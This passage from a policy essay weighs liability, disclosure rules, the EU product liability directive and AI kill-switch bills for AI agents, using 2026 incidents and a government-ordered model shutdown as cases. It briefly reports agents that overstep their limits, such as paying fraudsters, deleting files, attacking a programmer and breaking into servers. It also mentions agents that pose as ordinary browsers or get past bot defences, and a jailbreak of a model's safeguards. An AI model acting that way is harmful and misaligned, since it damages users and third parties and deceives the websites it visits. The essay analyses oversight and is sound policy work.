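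They argue that autonomous AI breaks the link between control and responsibility. The law can hold people responsible for what they control, and control requires some knowledge of what might happen. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means. The manufacturer, for example, told its agent to pay the week's invoices but never decided how. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reached its decision.

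The relevant knowledge may also be divided among several companies. The model's developer might know that the model sometimes confuses currencies, the software company might know that its payment tool doesn't check them, and only the manufacturer knows that it has suppliers in Japan. Each company might have acted reasonably on what it knew. Reed and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy discourages companies from sharing such information, and that some risks appear only when the parts work together.

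The argument is weaker if courts define the foreseeable risk broadly. A manufacturer can predict that an agent with access to a bank account might make a wrong payment, even if it can't predict which one. Reed and colleagues accept that users may foresee general categories of risk. A court could then ask whether the manufacturer set a payment limit, which doesn't require anyone to explain the model's reasoning.

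Some regulators already reject autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results. Reed and colleagues add that such strict duties often soften in practice, since regulators tend to be lenient with companies that followed official guidance.

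Liability can also discourage good monitoring, because detailed logs may reveal a danger to a company and then prove that it knew, while a company with few logs can claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies will prefer ignorance when they would learn of a danger too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible. A legal duty to keep logs would prevent companies from choosing to keep few.

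### The new product liability rules

Product liability avoids the argument about foreseeability, because a victim must show that a product was defective, not that its maker was careless. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The revised directive applies from 9 December 2026.

Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A business that sells an AI tool becomes liable for damage the tool causes, even without proof that the business was at fault, as the maker of a kettle already is. The business can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. EU countries have to write the directive into national law, but five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not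 yet sent its bill to parliament.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and private data, and only individuals can claim under it.

| What the agent does | Could the victim use the directive? |
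|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Pays a manufacturer's money to a fraudster | No, because the victim is a company and the loss is financial |
| Unfairly rejects a job applicant | Not for the discrimination or the lost job alone |
| Publishes an attack on a programmer | Only for a recognised psychological injury, and not against someone who gave the software away non-commercially |
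| Breaks into another company's servers | No, because the victim is a company |

The directive would therefore have done little to help the victims of the 2026 incidents. It matters more for agents that control physical equipment or manage people's private files.

Contracts determine who bears many of the financial losses that the directive doesn't cover. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent. A large client might negotiate better terms, but someone without a contract can't.

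A mandate could make product liability more effective. Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. If the law required a gate on permanent deletions, the family with the lost photographs could show that the gate was missing. Without such a rule, they would have to argue about how much safety people are entitled to expect from an agent, which is a hard question for a new technology.

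The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more cases by making fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over reviving the rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. The recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible when an agent causes harm during a test.

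### When compensation comes too late

Defenders of liability can fairly reply that it also helps prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Liability may be enough for most financial losses, since a court can order a company to return €4,200 and the victim is then roughly where they started.

Damages compensate poorly for a leaked medical record or a ruined reputation, and they can't make up for a death. The threat of damages also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $500 million faces the same maximum loss whether its agents cause $1 billion of damage or $50 billion, so its owners have no additional financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

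Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but says it "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives are misaligned. This argument is most convincing for catastrophic and irreversible harm, and much weaker as a reason to mandate runtime controls for an agent that can lose only its owner's money.

### What companies disclose

Disclosure could help customers choose safer agents and help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, is the best source on what companies publish when disclosure is mostly voluntary.

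The researchers started with 95 candidates and chose 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be popular or come from a significant company, such as one worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields about each agent, covering details such as its tools, approval steps and safety tests.

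They used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of those 227, 135 concerned safety, even though only 240 of the 1,350 fields did.

| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
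|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, companies published no internal safety test results. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model behind it. This is a serious gap because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. Disclosure varied widely between companies. The researchers found information in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

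A company that leaves a field blank may still have the control. Providers of business platforms may give customers the details privately, and a company may have reasons not to describe its defences. But outsiders such as researchers and courts can't rely on information that a company keeps to itself.

Lawmakers could require companies to publish the missing information, as some American states now do for the largest developers' safety frameworks. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and structured requirements may be necessary. Better disclosure would help the manufacturer compare invoice agents before buying one. It would do much less for the people an agent affects, because they don't choose it and may not know it exists. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six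 presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

### What companies do without a legal duty

The same index contains good evidence that companies build some runtime controls out of self-interest, because customers want them or because accidents are bad for business. For 20 of the 30 agents, the companies documented a way to pause or stop the agent, although no AI law in Europe or the United States required one at the time. Three coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as changing files, and four browser agents did so before risky steps such as logging in or making a payment.

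Customers' demands have had a clearer effect on data security than on how agents behave. All but five of the agents had documented compliance with a standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information. Business customers often ask suppliers for proof that they meet these standards. Yet nine agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions, and seven of the 13 business platforms let customers set up safeguards but had no documented sandbox or other containment.

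Competition has not made the stricter design standard either. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, carried on by itself once a user had started it. Customers could choose either. Browser Use advertised its agent's ability to get past websites' defences against automated visitors, which may appeal to the agent's users but burdens the websites' owners.

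Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also promote safety. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing from a few recruits. He sees a similar effect with some customers.

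This account is plausible, but he has an interest in it and gives no figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Both effects can occur together, since companies may compete on safety features that customers and recruits notice while neglecting those that protect strangers.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests how far a company will go alone. Amodei wants a law that would stop developers from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A company that waits alone has good reason to choose the shorter period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the voluntary wait would delay it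 by about two weeks, though both figures are very uncertain.

Insurance could make self-interest stronger. An insurer could charge the manufacturer less if a gate checked every payment, or refuse to cover an agent without one. To set a fair price, the insurer would need to know how often agents fail and how much each control helps, and companies publish little about either. Liability insurance also covers only what a company might have to pay. If most victims of an agent can't sue successfully, the premium will be low and the insurer will have little reason to demand better controls.

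Customers push suppliers harder when the law makes them answer for what those suppliers do. Reed and colleagues describe an FCA rule that requires British financial firms to make sure outside IT suppliers report important problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data. IT suppliers responded by offering special contracts for financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist making similar promises, because agents' behavior is hard to predict. Even so, the example suggests that a duty on deployers can change what providers offer, without a law on what providers must build.

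### Do lawmakers know what to require?

Reed and colleagues also raise the most serious doubt about whether workable controls exist. They say that methods for correcting an agent's unwanted behaviour are a research topic, and they question whether regulators know enough about the risks of each use to tell companies how to manage them. They would probably rely on companies to devise their own safeguards and share much more information. They criticise detailed rules that let a company comply by ticking boxes.

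Yet they conclude that a company must use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, and that reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. This is an argument for runtime controls, although it lets the company choose which ones to use.

The two positions are compatible if the law specifies a control only when that control is simple, such as a daily payment limit, and lets companies choose their own controls for actions that are harder to check, such as publishing a blog post or negotiating a contract.

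Microsoft, which sells agents and might prefer flexible rules, funded the research by Reed and colleagues. But the researchers also propose extending regulation to the companies that supply AI, which would include Microsoft.

### A developer's case for binding rules

Amodei accepts that self-interest is not enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his reasoning that a single careless company can endanger the public even if all the others operate safely. A law can bind a company that would otherwise refuse to operate safely.

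His November essay proposes five elements for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
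- A waiting period would limit how quickly new models could help to build their successors.
- Further rules would moderate the pace at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants these rules to add to liability, not replace it. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should still pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Otherwise a company could meet an outdated requirement, ignore a danger it knew about and escape responsibility.

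A chief executive who asks for regulation may hope it will burden smaller competitors more than their own company, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this. But several of the proposals would also burden Anthropic. The government could stop the company's most valuable models from reaching the market, and outsiders would see how its safeguards work.

The five principles do not require a specific runtime control such as an action gate, a permission limit or a shutdown switch. They come closest in requiring risk assessments to cover monitoring and in the role they give evaluators. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that evaluators judge whether a company's risk controls are adequate and verify that they "operate as described". An evaluator could therefore have criticised OpenAI for testing agents without a monitor that could pause them. Whether OpenAI then had to install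 one would have depended on the government's response.

The proposals also apply only to frontier AI companies. They would not require the manufacturer to limit its invoice agent's payments, or the person running an OpenClaw agent to approve what it publishes.

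## Could a mandate do more harm than good?

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The department used export-control law and did not need a kill-switch act, but opponents of a mandate can now point to a case in which a government order took a leading model offline.

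That case supports some objections far better than others, because a mandate does not have to involve shutdown orders. It could instead require logging, which cannot take a hospital's software offline.

### Is it too early to write the rules?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply before they could read those standards. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, points to the same problem in the United States, where the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had not finished its security standards for agents by August. Detailed rules can also go out of date, and Anthropic found them too rigid even in its own safety policy.

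Lawmakers can answer much of this by requiring simple controls and leaving the details open. The American rule for brokers, for example, still applies to trading software written long after it took effect. Waiting also leaves people unprotected. Because of the EU's delay, the Act will start requiring logs and a stop function for recruitment agents 16 months later than planned. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once the standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

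The objection is much stronger when a law depends on judging how dangerous something is. Anthropic says developers have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) argues that Congress should establish a standard rating system like the one for software vulnerabilities.

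Until such a scale exists, an official who can order a shutdown for a "severe" risk would have to decide what "severe" means. That is a good reason to delay severity triggers and detailed specifications, but a weak one for delaying logs or payment limits.

### Do the costs protect large companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies support rules because smaller rivals will struggle to afford them. If an action gate and its yearly tests cost €40,000, they would take up 10% of revenue for a company that sells €400,000 of invoice agents a year, but 0.1% for one that sells €40 million.

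Anthropic's jailbreak scale lends some support to the charge. Some of the industry's largest companies are drafting a standard that Anthropic hopes will become a basis for rules covering everyone, and they might define a serious flaw in a way that suits their own products. They have invited other developers to join, but a small company may not have the staff to take part.

The shutdown bills, however, mostly burden the companies that Sacks accuses. A start-up that builds agents on those companies' models would have no obligations under either the AI Kill Switch Act or Amodei's plan.

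Cost is a more serious objection to a rule that applies to agents based on what they can do, because that rule would cover small companies. Maldonado recommends exemptions for legitimate research by universities, small developers and small businesses. Extending those exemptions to agents in everyday use would be harder to justify, because a small company's agent can do as much harm as a large company's.

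Lawmakers could instead place the duty on a company that can meet it for many others. If the seller of an invoice agent builds one gate for 200 customers, the €40,000 cost comes to €200 per customer. Costs that grow with use, such as the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring, also favour large firms less, because a company doing a tenth of the work would need roughly a tenth of the computing. The objection therefore applies mainly to duties with high fixed costs, and applies less to a public power to order shutdowns, which costs a company little until an official uses it.

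### Could a required switch make agents less safe?

O'Grady's main objection is that a mandatory kill switch would be a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to exploit. If agents ran parts of the banking system or the power grid, a criminal who gained control of the switch could stop them all at once. O'Grady compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year.

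The comparison has limits, some of which O'Grady accepts. The chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Another limit is that the flaw the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the government out but did not let strangers listen in. The chip is therefore a better example of a required control that failed than of one that attackers turned against its users.

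Companies that host models can already shut them down. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline within hours of the June order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep that ability, without giving officials a switch of their own. Someone could still misuse a company's switch, and the danger grows with the number of customers it affects. A law could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve any broad shutdown.

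A shutdown switch that doesn't work can also do harm if people take more risks because they rely on it. Colgan and colleagues doubt that officials could count on cutting the electricity, and they add that if private companies refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. They think current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Human approval can create the same false confidence, since testers in Anthropic's study refused few of the dangerous commands.

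False assurance is a good reason to reject a law that requires a switch or an approval step but no check that it works. But companies can also reassure the public with untested controls when there is no law. Independent testing, which California's recommendations include, would address this problem better than leaving the controls voluntary. Logs carry less of this risk because they are meant only to provide a record, although an incomplete record can mislead an investigator.

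### Who suffers when a model goes offline?

Anthropic's customers had no warning of the government-ordered shutdown in June. Maldonado expects careful buyers to respond by splitting their work between suppliers, paying for backup systems and hesitating to use the most capable American models in critical operations. Those precautions cost money even if no government orders another shutdown.

The effect on hospitals was probably smaller than some accounts suggest. Maldonado writes that British lawmakers said hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes one of them, Alistair Carns, as saying hospitals were "piloting" it. A hospital trying out a model loses much less than one that depends on it, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The same order could do far more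 damage a year later.

Security teams also lost a useful tool. Elly Rostoum, writing for the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, reports that Anthropic asked security expert Katie Moussouris to assess the research behind the order. Moussouris concluded the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Rostoum explains that defenders need the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

Ted Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as protection against systems that can cause catastrophic harm, which could justify a great deal of disruption. Suppose 10,000 businesses each lose €5,000 for every day they go without a model, so that switching it off for a day costs €50 million. If there is a 1% chance that the model would otherwise cause a disaster that day, and the shutdown would prevent it, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than:

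€50 million ÷ 0.01 = €5 billion

If the whole risk came from 100 of those customers, suspending only them would cost €500,000 and be worthwhile if the possible disaster would cost more than €50 million. The bill defines a loss of control so broadly that an official could consider a widespread shutdown for a small problem, and the only safeguard would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

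Narrower measures were available in June. Mythos 5 returned first to about 100 vetted American institutions, which Maldonado takes as proof that the government had other options. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, but customers get slightly worse service instead of none.

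Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to choose the least disruptive measure, but officials can do that only if the company has built one. The disruption in June is therefore an argument for requiring companies to prepare graded controls, as well as against broad shutdown orders. Preparing for that particular order would not have been easy, because Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality to exclude only foreign nationals, and collecting that information creates its own privacy risk.

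### Who may switch off what, and when?

The table compares the June order and the main shutdown bill on the three questions Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier raise about kill switches, plus an added question about appeals.

| Question | The June order | The AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown? | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
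| What may the order stop? | Foreign nationals' access to two named models, which in practice meant everyone's | Whatever is proportionate to the incident, up to the whole system |
| When may officials use it? | No published standard | After a covered incident, which the bill defines broadly |
| How can the company object? | It negotiated privately | It can appeal, but must obey in the meantime |

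Public fear could encourage officials to act too soon. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official who waits and turns out to be wrong will probably face more blame than one who shuts down a harmless model.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the June order was justified. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

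Anthropic says weaker models could also find everything the technique revealed. It tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own, and all eight could reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government imposed no similar controls on that model.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic has a stake in its own test results and the government presented its evidence orally. That is a serious fault in the procedure, whoever was right about the danger. Maldonado points out that the two sides ended the matter through private letters, which set no public standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

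The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein called it plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The government could avoid that problem by treating a model's individual answers as the controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds this hard to reconcile with the order, which named the models rather than particular answers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

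An earlier dispute shows that a government can heavily pressure an AI company without switching anything off. The policy analyst Dean Ball told Yascha Mounk that Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract in June 2024 for the use of Claude in classified work. The contract restricted mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, among other uses. Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow any lawful use. The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the two disputed uses would be unlawful, but Anthropic would not drop its limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Rostoum, the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

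The government is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that can change or withdraw a model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government must be able to stop any AI system that a mission depends on, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep working if the relationship with the supplier fails. But Anthropic was defending limits the Pentagon had accepted when it signed the contract. A dissatisfied customer can end a contract, but the designation went further, and Lawfare expected it to have huge consequences for Anthropic's business.

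Courts have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

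President Trump has spoken against AI regulation, but reports differ on how broadly. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would include strict American laws as well as international ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) supports the narrower reading that he meant international regulation, as does his repeated earlier rejection of international AI governance. On either reading, his administration resists general rules but had already used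 a special order against one company.

Rejecting kill-switch laws would not take this leverage away, because neither dispute depended on one. Rozenshtein and Maldonado both conclude that Congress should set standards and procedures for such orders. Maldonado would require written notice, time to fix the problem and a way to appeal.

Amodei had asked for a similar system. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order. Rozenshtein adds that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure for catastrophic risks offers some of that protection.

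A statute could also make shutdowns more common, because officials would no longer need to stretch the meaning of another law to order one. The risk of abuse is therefore a strong objection to a shutdown power with loose conditions, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but a much weaker objection to a duty to limit payments or keep logs. Officials could use such a duty to inspect a company they disliked more often than its competitors, but not to switch off its models.

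### What about models that nobody can recall?

A shutdown order works only if the government can reach a company that controls the model. Maldonado concludes that any required evaluation of a downloadable model has to come before publication. Governments may need sanctions or other international remedies to deal with foreign models. In the summer, Rostoum expected Chinese models, many of which have fewer safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones.

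Restricting an American model could therefore push users towards models that no American authority can monitor or stop. Maldonado wants officials to show, before restricting a model, that its dangerous ability isn't already available elsewhere. The June order might have failed that test, because an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, was one of the eight models that reproduced the demonstration.

The possibility of a shutdown may also drive foreign customers away. O'Grady doubts that other governments will want American agents if the law requires a remote kill switch. But the US government has already cut foreign users off once without such a law. Publishing the conditions for a shutdown might reassure foreign customers by reducing the present uncertainty, although American officials would still apply those conditions.

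A law can be useful without reaching every model. If hosted models gain a dangerous ability three months before downloadable ones, restricting the hosted models could give defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. The objection is also weak against payment limits, logs and other controls in the software around a model, because they work just as well with a downloaded Chinese model.

All of these duties are harder to enforce against anonymous operators. Lawmakers would probably have to act through the services those operators' agents use, such as blog hosts.
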